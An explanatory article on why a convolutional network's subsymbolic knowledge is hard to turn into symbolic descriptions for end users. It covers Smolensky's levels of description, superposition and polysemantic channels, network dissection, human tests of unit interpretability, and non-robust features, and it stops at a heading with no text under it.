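# Subsymbolic knowledge in convolutional networks and the difficulty of explaining it to users

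## What a convolutional network knows, and in what form

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a kind of artificial neural network for processing images. It receives a picture as a grid of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a score for each possible answer, such as "cat", "dog" and "lorry", or "malignant" and "benign". Engineers choose the general layout, but nobody writes the steps that lead to those scores. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until the scores agree with the labels people have given a large set of example pictures. The design dates from the 1980s and borrows from studies of the visual cortex, where some cells respond to a small local pattern and others combine those responses over a surrounding area.

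A CNN's knowledge is stored in its weights. This knowledge is *subsymbolic*, meaning that it consists of numerical elements finer than the concepts people consciously use for the task. A *symbolic description* is an account in words or logical rules whose terms refer to things people can recognise. Explaining a CNN mostly means trying to turn its subsymbolic knowledge into a symbolic description, usually for *end users*, the people who use a model's predictions but did not build it, such as a radiologist using a diagnostic program or someone identifying a mushroom with a phone.

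### From pixels to class scores

The operation that gives the network its name is easy to do by hand. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the brightness underneath, adds up the products, moves the filter along by a pixel and does the same again. The university course text *The Convolution Operation* illustrates this with a 3×3 filter that compares the left and right columns of each patch. One version of it is

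$$F=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Take a strip of picture three pixels high and five wide, dark on the left and bright on the right, so that every row reads 10, 10, 10, 200, 200. In its first position the filter covers three dark columns, and the sum is 3 × (10 − 10) = 0. One step to the right it covers 10, 10, 200 and gives 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. The last position covers 10, 200, 200 and gives 570 again. So the output is 0, 570, 570: nothing where the picture is uniform, a large number where there is a vertical edge. A horizontal edge would give zero, since the left and right columns would then match. (Mathematicians would call this cross-correlation, because true convolution flips the filter first. When training sets the weights, the difference does not matter.)

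The network then applies a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that function, this filter responds to dark-to-bright edges but not to bright-to-dark ones, because their output of −570 becomes zero.

The grid of responses from one filter is called a *channel*, or *unit*, and records how strongly the filter responds at each place. MIT's lecture notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describe how k filters turn one image into k channels, which the network stacks as the input to its next layer. The notes also mention that computer vision researchers used to spend a lot of time designing filters by hand. Those researchers knew what each filter was for because they had chosen it, whereas a CNN's filters are set by training, which leaves no record of what each one is for.

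From the second layer on, a filter no longer looks at brightness. It looks at all the channels below it at once, and the number of weights grows accordingly. Bishop and Bishop's textbook *Deep Learning* gives the count: a filter M pixels square over C channels has M²C weights, whatever the size of the image, plus one constant called a bias. A 3×3 filter over 256 channels therefore has 2,304 weights. A layer that produces 256 new channels needs 256 such filters:

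$$3\times 3\times 256\times 256 = 589{,}824$$

That is one layer of moderate width, leaving out its 256 biases, and a CNN may have dozens of layers.

Stacking layers also widens the view. A unit two 3×3 layers up depends on a 5×5 region of the picture, and three layers up on a 7×7 region. Pooling steps, which merge neighbouring responses, widen it faster. At the top, many CNNs average each channel over the whole picture and compute the score for class k as a weighted sum of those averages:

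$$s_k=b_k+\sum_c w_{kc}\,\bar a_c$$

Here $\bar a_c$ is the average of channel c, $w_{kc}$ is the weight connecting it to class k, and $b_k$ is a bias. A final formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the largest number.

Anyone who has a CNN's weights can repeat every multiplication. In *Intersymbolic AI*, Platzer (2024) gives CNNs as an example of subsymbolic AI and argues that their computations are easy to follow, but that it is hard to say what a single weight from the middle of the network means or to justify it. Every operator in a logical formula has its own meaning, whereas only the network as a whole has an effect that people can interpret.

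### Smolensky's two levels

The term "subsymbolic" comes from an argument about the human mind. In the 1980s, most computer models of thought used explicit rules to manipulate symbols, each corresponding roughly to a word. A rival group, the connectionists, built models from networks of simple numerical units. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) tried to state precisely how the two kinds of model differ. He singles out a large class of networks in which each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. Although he was writing about cognition, this description also covers the units of a CNN.

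Smolensky distinguishes two levels of description for such a system. The *conceptual level* uses the concepts that people consciously apply to the task. The *subconceptual level* uses the activities of individual units, which he calls *subsymbols* because many of them together represent what a symbolic program would represent with one symbol. One of his examples is a model of English past tenses that represents the word "go" as a large pattern over phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A phonetician could explain that feature, but speakers do not consciously use it when they talk.

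He then proposes three hypotheses about what he calls the intuitive processor, meaning whatever produces people's behavior when they are not consciously following rules.

- **Hypothesis 8a.** The state of the processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A differential equation governs how the numbers change, and the numerical parameters in that equation are the processor's knowledge. (A CNN that runs once from input to output is a simpler case, but its knowledge likewise lies in its weights.)
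- **Hypothesis 8b.** Whatever in the processor has the meaning of a conscious concept is a complex pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. This is a *distributed representation*.
- **Hypothesis 8c.** Descriptions of the processor that are complete, formal and precise are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level.

How far 8b holds for trained CNNs is an empirical question. Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are directly relevant to it.

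Hypothesis 8c is easy to overstate, and Smolensky nearly does so himself when he writes in his one-sentence summary that the system "does not admit" such a description at the conceptual level. Dietrich and Fields objected that a consistent mapping from patterns to concepts would supply one in principle. Smolensky replied that they had ignored the word "tractable". He was asking whether anyone could get the description into a form usable for building models, making predictions and giving explanations, not whether it existed in principle.

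The three adjectives also have to apply together. Dropping any one of them makes conceptual descriptions possible. These can be incomplete, covering only some aspects of the processing; informal, describing complex behaviour in qualitative terms; or imprecise, holding only approximately or under idealised conditions. One of Smolensky's examples is a small hand-built network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always reaches the right answer, so Ohm's law formally describes its behaviour under those conditions. Given contradictory information, it breaks the law where it must and satisfies as many of the other constraints as it can.

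Consider a network of 40 units, each standing for a feature a room might have, such as a ceiling or a toilet. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network settles into a state in which the room also has a coffee cup and no fireplace. No unit stands for "kitchen" or "bathroom", but the states it tends to settle into are close to typical rooms of each kind. Anyone who thinks of the network as having a notion of a bathroom can therefore predict its behavior fairly well. Smolensky calls such descriptions informal and perhaps merely metaphorical, but still useful.

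His model for this is physics. Newton's laws are strictly false if quantum theory is true, but within a known range they follow from it to a good approximation, so engineers are right to keep explaining things with them. An approximate explanation is justified only when someone has shown, from the lower level, where it holds and how closely. A plausible sentence about what a CNN "looks for" has usually not met that condition, and much of the work on explanation methods is about finding out whether it could.

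In a commentary printed with the article, Van Gulick thought it more important to ask at which level one finds generalisations that give insight than to ask about completeness and precision. Smolensky replied that both questions matter. For an end user, Van Gulick's question is probably the more pressing, since no user needs a complete account of 589,824 weights. But an insight is of little use if it fails on the next picture, and the only way to find out whether it will is to compare it with what the network computes.

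Smolensky is a limited authority here because he formulates these hypotheses but expressly declines to argue for them. They make the claim about CNNs precise, but the evidence for it has to come from trained networks.

### What goes missing when knowledge is not in words

Early in the article Smolensky asks why sciences, laws and organisations put their knowledge into language. He finds that knowledge in this form has three properties: many people can access it, different people can reliably check whether someone has validly reached a conclusion, and a novice with almost no experience of the subject can apply it.

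A checklist for suspicious moles includes four signs: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour and a diameter above six millimetres. A patient can read it, two doctors who disagree about the border can settle the matter with a magnifying glass, and a student can start using it in the first week. A CNN may be more accurate, but users can't check, dispute or pass on its knowledge in these ways. The hospital can publish the weights, but reading them doesn't reveal what the network has learned about moles. Two people can rerun the program and get the same score, which confirms the arithmetic but not whether the conclusion is sound. A student can't learn from the weights and has to watch the network's answers instead.

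People are in a similar position with much of their own knowledge. Smolensky assigns perception, practised movement, fluent speech and nearly all other skilled performance to the intuitive processor. He notes that an expert's individual knowledge lacks the same three properties: others cannot inspect it, it is not completely reliable, and it depends on long experience. A birdwatcher who recognises a sparrow at a glance and then mentions the streaked back has given a reason, but on this view the reason may cover only part of what led to the recognition. It would be odd to demand from a CNN a complete explanation that no human observer can give. However, the birdwatcher's partial reason uses concepts that the listener shares, and the listener has some idea of how people misidentify birds, while neither is safe to assume with a CNN.

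### Is there a symbolic program underneath?

If a network, described at the right level, were running a symbolic program, an exact account of it in symbols would exist and would only have to be found. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that a network would have to work this way to be a model of the mind. They start from what they call systematicity. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", whereas someone who learns a language from a phrase book could easily know one and not the other. They extend the argument to vision, where an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can surely also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. Representations built from reusable parts explain this pattern. A network can be systematic or not, depending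 on its weights, so Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that it does not explain systematicity unless it merely implements a symbolic system. They add that fine-grained features do not distinguish networks from symbolic systems, since symbolic theories had long used them too.

Smolensky answered that distributed patterns do have parts, but of a different sort. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern for coffee in the context of a cup, which includes brown liquid with a flat top, hot liquid, a burnt smell, and brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a different pattern. These patterns are similar enough to function much as a symbol would, but none of them is *the* pattern for coffee. If CNNs are like this, someone looking for "wheel" or "fur" inside one should expect to find a family of related patterns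 without sharp boundaries.

Smolensky also conceded that systematicity follows almost automatically in symbolic systems but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in networks, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) recount in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. The first claim is open to dispute. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the philosopher Aizawa's argument that symbols with reusable parts do not guarantee systematicity either.

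Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks combine familiar elements, produce novelty and learn from few examples in ways that used to count as evidence for symbols in the human mind. Drawing on the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, they propose that symbolic systems describe the problem a mind or network is solving (the computational level), while subsymbolic processes describe how it approximates the solution (the algorithmic level). The two descriptions are compatible, just as aerodynamics and the anatomy of wings both explain how birds fly.

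Most of their evidence comes from language models built on the transformer, a different architecture from the CNN. They stress that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems had generated, such as language, computer code and mathematics. Symbolic systems don't generate photographs, although the photographs' labels are words. So it is less clear for a CNN than for a language model that a tidy symbolic system exists for it to approximate.

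Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute even the case for transformers. They retested a small transformer that Lake and Baroni had trained to translate invented words into rows of coloured discs. Griffiths and colleagues cite this model as part of their evidence. On 100 new test strings from a grammar the model supposedly handled, it was fully correct on 51, partly correct on 24 and always wrong on 25. It had been trained on rules with outputs of two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. Nobody has yet shown that networks of this kind contain an exact symbolic program, so a user who is given a crisp rule for a CNN's behaviour has reason to ask how often the rule fails.

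### Three things "explaining the model" can mean

A logical proof shows both how a conclusion was reached and why it is correct given the premises, so a reader who accepts the premises needs nothing more to rely on it. Platzer's example is the inference that if rain makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. With a CNN, showing how an output was produced, showing why it is correct, and giving someone enough reason to rely on it are separate tasks, but the word "explanation" is used for all three.

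In another of Platzer's examples, all the training pictures with rain were taken at night and all those without rain by day. A network may then learn to detect darkness instead of rain and still label every training picture correctly. Testing it on pictures held back from training does not expose the mistake, because they come from the same collection.

*Describing the inner computation* here would mean reporting that the channels feeding the "rain" score respond to dark pixels. The standard for such a description is *faithfulness*, or how closely it matches what the network computes.

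*Justifying one prediction* means giving grounds for believing it. If a network correctly classifies a picture as a rainy night, someone could justify the prediction by pointing to the streaks under the street lamp and the shine on the road. These are good grounds, but the justification is unfaithful if they played no part in producing the prediction.

*Helping a user decide whether to rely on the model* is a third task. Telling the user that the training images included no daytime rain would accomplish most of it, even though this doesn't describe a channel or justify a prediction. The test is whether people then accept the network's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. A related measure is *simulatability*, how well a person can predict the model's output after seeing explanations.

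The distinction applies both to *post-hoc* explanations, which are computed for a model that was not trained to be explainable, and to explanations from models that are *interpretable by design*, which compute their predictions through steps meant for people to read. It matters most when a method succeeds at one task and its makers claim success at another. A picture that highlights the wet road would reassure almost any user of the rain detector, but the detector relies on darkness, and users would find this out only when it missed rain during the day.

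## Why a single channel seldom corresponds to a word

The simplest symbolic description of a CNN would be a dictionary with one entry per channel, in which channel 1 might mean "fur" and channel 2 "wheel". To explain a prediction, one would look up the channels that added most to the class score and read off their names. This works only if each channel responds to one *concept*, meaning a feature that people can recognise and name. (A *feature* is any property of an image that the network's activations respond to, whether or not anyone has a word for it.)

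A channel may not correspond to a single word for two reasons. First, many channels may share one concept. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports more than a hundred dog-related channels in a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. The network's training data helps explain this number, since it learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, over a hundred of which are dog breeds. Second, a channel may be polysemantic, which means it responds to several unrelated things. This is a more serious problem for the dictionary because no single word fits such a channel. A distributed representation in Smolensky's sense has both problems.

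### Six features in four channels

Suppose a layer has four channels and the network needs to record six features, each of which is either present or absent. With one channel per feature, two features would be left out. But four channels form exactly six pairs, so the network can give each feature a pair:

| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
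| wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| brick | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| leaf | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lettering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| flame | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When a feature is present, it adds its row of the table to the layer's activations. Channel 1 therefore responds to fur, wheels and brick, and each of the other channels also responds to three unrelated features. No single word describes channel 1, but the layer still records fur, as joint activity in channels 1 and 2. If the four activations are coordinates in a four-dimensional space, each row is a direction in that space. Storing more features than there are channels, by giving them overlapping directions, is called *superposition*.

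The next layer can read the feature stored in channels i and j with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+x_j-1)$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of channel i, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If only fur is present, the activations are 1, 1, 0, 0. Fur reads as 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Wheel, brick, leaf and lettering each share one channel with fur and read as 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Flame shares none and gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The same holds for any other feature on its own, so the reading is exact whenever one feature is present.

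The formula fails when two features are present. Fur and flame use separate pairs of channels and together produce 1, 1, 1, 1. Every pair then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the formula reports all six features as present. A better formula would not help here, because wheel with lettering and brick with leaf produce the same values. Fur and wheel, which share channel 1, produce 2, 1, 1, 0. The formula wrongly reports brick and leaf as well, but a better one could identify fur and wheel, since no other combination produces those values.

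Whether sharing channels works better than reserving them depends on how rare the features are. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of pictures, two or more occur together in about 0.15% of pictures, and the shared code fails only on those. A layer that reserved its four channels for four features and ignored the other two would miss something in about 2% of pictures. When each feature occurs in 10% of pictures, the error rate is 11% with sharing and 19% with reserved channels. Sharing causes more errors than reserving once each feature occurs in more than roughly 22% of pictures.

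Training does produce such codes, at least in very small networks. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct it. The networks represented some features in dimensions of their own, represented others in shared dimensions, and dropped the rest, depending on how rare and important the features were (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

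### How many directions fit

In the four-channel code, two features that share a channel have directions 60 degrees apart. Wide layers can hold a great many directions that are much closer to perpendicular to one another. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide.

Take a layer with d channels and draw N directions at random, tossing a coin to set each coordinate to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. A standard inequality from probability theory puts the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε, in either direction, at no more than $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/2}$. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that even one pair overlaps too much is below $N^2e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/2}$. This is at most 1 as long as

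$$N\le e^{\varepsilon^2 d/4}$$

and so some draw of that many directions must succeed. The number that fit therefore grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For 2,048 channels, the width of ResNet-50's last layer before the class scores, and a tolerance of 0.2 (angles between about 78 and 102 degrees), the formula guarantees some 780 million directions. The tolerance matters enormously, though. At 0.1 the guarantee shrinks to 167, which is useless, since the layer has 2,048 exactly perpendicular directions anyway.

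There is also a limit from the other side. However carefully one chooses N directions, with N larger than d, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}$$

or more, a result known as the Welch bound. For six features in four channels that is 0.32. For very many features in 2,048 channels it approaches 0.022.

A layer can have room for many feature directions without allowing every feature to be read. In the four-channel code, fur and flame are exactly perpendicular, yet they are among the pairs that no formula can decode. When k features are present at once, each can interfere slightly with the reading of the others, and these errors add up. Shi and colleagues summarise how wide the layer must be. If one fixed linear formula per feature has to work for every combination of k features, the width must grow nearly as k². A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features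 that accounts for the activations needs a width only roughly proportional to k, provided the directions are suitable. Either way, superposition relies on most features being absent from most pictures.

### Channels that do match a concept

None of this proves that trained CNNs work this way, and some of their channels do match a word fairly well. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out to count them. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, enlarged its grid of responses to the size of the picture, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared the marked region M with the labelled region L for every concept:

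$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}$$

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the relevant images. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and labeled it with the highest-scoring concept.

That threshold is low. If the channel marks 100 pixels and the label covers 100, eight shared pixels are enough, since 8/192 = 0.042. The threshold is stricter for large concepts, because the channel is allowed to mark only half a percent of positions. When a concept fills 5% of the pixels, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.1.

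Bau and colleagues also had people check the labels. They used AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise places. For each channel, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The first test used descriptions that people had written in earlier work. For the channels that passed, a second group judged the same descriptions, and raters also judged the automatic labels.

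| Layer | Channels with an accepted human description | Human descriptions accepted by the second group | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the top layer, raters accepted the automatic label for about 138 of 256 channels, even though the test covered only channels that people had already been able to describe. The lower layers mostly detect colours and textures, while detectors for objects and their parts appear mostly in the fifth layer.

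*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more sceptical about the same work. Even in the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of channels passed the 0.04 threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any channel. The best examples shown overlap by no more than 30%. Overlap also does not establish a channel's function, since a channel may activate on lamps without the network using it to recognise anything related to lamps. Testing for function requires removing the channel and seeing what changes.

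### Are the channels special?

If a CNN spreads its features over many channels, there is no obvious reason to study single channels rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activate one unit with the images that score highest on a random weighted combination of units. The images within each set seemed to share a recognisable theme, so the researchers concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations.

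Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of those channels. The mixing was a rotation of the space, so it lost no information. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the modified network gives exactly the same answers. If concepts lay equally in all directions, the number of distinct concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it by less.

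So channels are special, at least in this network and for the concepts on this list. This is probably because ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives training some reason to align features with channels. Szegedy and colleagues' observation can still be true, because they judged the themes by eye, and a person can find something in common among almost any handful of extreme images. Bau and colleagues used a stricter test, measuring agreement with a list fixed in advance over the whole collection. However, a fifth of the distinct detectors survived a random rotation, so a match between some channels and a concept is weak evidence that those channels are dedicated to it.

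### Clocks, cauliflowers and mops

The best-known polysemantic units come from InceptionV1, a 2014 CNN also called GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer et al., 2025) reports that channel 1660 of ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

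They also showed that such a channel combines separate streams of evidence. They calculated how much each channel in the layer below contributes to channel 1660 for pictures of clocks and for pictures of cauliflowers. The two patterns of contributions had a cosine similarity of only 0.47. They then made two copies of the channel and deleted from each the incoming weights that mainly serve the other class. A third copy cancels the overlap between the first two, so the network's output does not change. Averaged over all the channels they split this way, the new channels gave 114% and 125% of the original response to pictures of their own class, and a small negative response to pictures of the other.

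A later method, described in *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), does this without class labels. Most of the reported results are for DINOv2, a vision transformer rather than a CNN. The method groups the cases that strongly activate a unit by what in the layer below causes the activation, then divides the unit's weights among subunits that add up to the original. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while a score for the similarity of each unit's top images rose from 36 to 65. But the method treats each unit on its own, so it separates the meanings mixed in one unit without bringing together a meaning spread over many. Subunits of different units may therefore end up with the same concept.

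It can be hard to tell whether the things a channel responds to are unrelated. Bau and colleagues show one GoogLeNet unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, and they describe both as generalisations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a ResNet-50 that uses one mop-like feature to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose white coat hangs in cords. Someone who has never seen a Komondor would call that channel polysemantic, while someone who has would say that it detects corded white strands, a single feature that has no common name.

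Polysemantic channels do not prove superposition either, because they can arise without it. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer, it had far fewer clean detectors but no more features than before. Shi and colleagues describe another cause, which Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. Random starting weights can push several features towards the same unit even when there are enough units for all of them, and training can leave them there. For language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis, and there is no reason to be more confident about CNNs.

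If crowding were the main cause, wider layers should have clearer channels, but the evidence is mixed. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 channels, many more detectors appeared, but at 1,024 and 2,048 channels the number of distinct concepts barely rose further. SemanticLens reports more polysemanticity in the narrow ResNet-18 than in wider ResNets. Tests with people have not shown a benefit from width.

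The method for recovering a layer's features depends on why they don't match its channels. If the layer has only rotated the features, finding the right axes is enough. If it represents more features than it has channels, recovering them requires a list of directions longer than the list of channels. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite the activations using a large dictionary, is meant to supply that list.

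### Pictures made for a channel

To learn what a channel responds to, researchers can search a large collection for the photographs that activate it most, or they can generate a picture that activates it strongly. The second method, *feature visualization*, starts from random noise and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each pixel would increase the channel's response. It changes all the pixels a little in the direction that increases the response and repeats the process many times. The network's weights stay fixed while the picture changes, which is the reverse of training. Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine patterns that activate the channel but mean nothing to a viewer. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after these changes remain.

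These synthetic images appear to isolate what a channel detects from the background clutter of a photograph, but they helped people less than real photographs did when Borowski and colleagues tested both on InceptionV1 in 2021. Participants saw either synthetic or real reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

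One plausible reason is that the new pictures were photographs, so participants with real references were comparing photographs with photographs. Another is that several photographs show how a feature varies and what tends to surround it, while an optimised image shows an extreme that no photograph reaches. A third is that a visualization of a polysemantic channel may show only one of its concepts or blend them into something unreadable, as Hesse and colleagues point out. Their image for channel 1660 contained bits of both clock and cauliflower.

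Newer methods make clearer pictures. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated sets of synthetic images for 100 features without knowing which method had produced each set, and a new method called EnergyDPS scored highest. The raters judged how clear the common theme was, but they did not have to predict how the feature would respond to a new photograph, the task on which earlier visualizations fell behind.

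### Testing whether people understand a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same two-choice task to test whether larger networks and larger training sets make single units easier to understand. There was some reason to expect this, since a larger network has less need for superposition, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions that resemble people's.

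The researchers compared nine networks. Seven were CNNs: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with wider layers, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand deliberately misleading images, and one trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The other two were vision transformers, one trained on the same captioned pictures. The researchers picked units at random by first choosing a layer and then a unit within it.

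In each trial, a participant saw two sets of nine images on opposite sides of the screen, one set that strongly activates the unit and one that activates it least. Between them were two new photographs, and the participant picked the one they thought more likely to activate the unit. About 30 people judged each unit. The study collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed its checks for inattentive or repeated participation.

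With real photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images helped less in every network for which the researchers made them. Neither a network's size nor its training data made a practical difference. GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine networks, has 6.8 million weights and ConvNeXt-B has 89 million, yet no network scored higher than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the transformers scored slightly lower. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, although units within the same network varied a great deal.

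The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two photographs were among those that activate the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, drawn from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. Performance dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that people understood well in the easiest version were not reliably easy to understand in the harder ones.

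Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs that the harder photographs belonged to a different kind of behaviour, which the references never showed. They found that activations tail off smoothly, with no separate hump at the top. It seems more likely that people had learned what the unit's most extreme images look like and little else. This is a serious gap for explaining predictions, because in a CNN that averages each channel over the picture, ordinary responses affect the class score as well as rare, extreme ones.

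Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tested only single units. If a network stores fur as joint activity in two channels, testing either channel alone cannot reveal it, so a low score does not mean that the network lacks human concepts. A high score also does not show that a unit has one meaning, because a participant who sees fur, wheels and brick among the nine references can match a new wheel to them without having a word for the channel.

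### Later versions of the test

The easy score also needs correcting for choices that participants can get right without knowing what a unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have scored about 50% by guessing, but they chose correctly 60.0% of the time with ResNet-50 and 53.6% with the transformer ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. Measured from these baselines, ResNet-50's 83% is a gain of 23 points and the transformer's 80% is a gain of about 27, which puts the transformer ahead. Roughly ten of the 33 points by which ResNet-50 beat guessing therefore required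 no idea of what its units respond to.

Human testing is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost around 25,000 dollars. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaces the human participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two photographs, the program subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating references from the average similarity to the strongly activating ones. The larger the gap between the two results, the higher the predicted chance of a correct choice.

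The score correlates at 0.80 with human performance on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that chance variation in the human answers would allow. It also predicted performance on untested units. The researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these in each of two CNNs and tested 236 new participants on them. Participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Since the program also uses similarity to the weakly activating images, a unit can probably score high through the same process of elimination that Colin and colleagues found in people.

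Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out an option. Participants studied example images for a feature and then either clicked where it would appear in a new photograph or described it in their own words. All six networks were vision transformers, and the features came from sparse autoencoders, so the results are weak evidence about single CNN channels. On a scale where 50 is chance, the typical pointing score ranged from 71 to 86, depending on the network. Participants did better on both tasks with networks whose features respond to small, confined regions, but this comparison covers only six networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link of this kind for single units.

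Participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions from one to five. They were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 had the lowest pointing score of the six networks and the least agreement between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

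## Image features that predict well but that people do not use

Even if superposition could be undone completely, so that every entry in the dictionary of a network's features responded to exactly one thing, some entries could still lack a name. Channel 1660 is hard to describe because it mixes two things that have names, clocks and cauliflowers. But a feature can also be hard to describe because it is a single pattern that people don't notice, or that they notice but don't use to tell objects apart.

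### Useful features and robust features

Much of the evidence for such features comes from *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that a network misclassifies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that many of them work by changing features that predict the class but that people can't see. Before this paper, researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as malfunctions.

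Take two classes with the labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho\ >\ 0$$

It is *robust* if some of that correlation survives the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ(x), such as all changes below a certain size:

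$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* passes the first test and fails the second.

The difference is easy to calculate for a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels. Let s be the typical variation among pictures along the pattern the feature measures. Scaling the feature's variance to 1 means dividing by s, so a change of size ε can shift the feature by up to ε/s and reduce its usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε/s. Suppose two features both have ρ = 0.4, and ε = 0.5. A broad contrast between light and dark areas, with s = 5, still has a usefulness of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A faint pattern with s = 0.25 drops to 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, which means it points to the wrong class. The two features predict equally well on unaltered pictures, so ordinary training does not favor the one that people can see.

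### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

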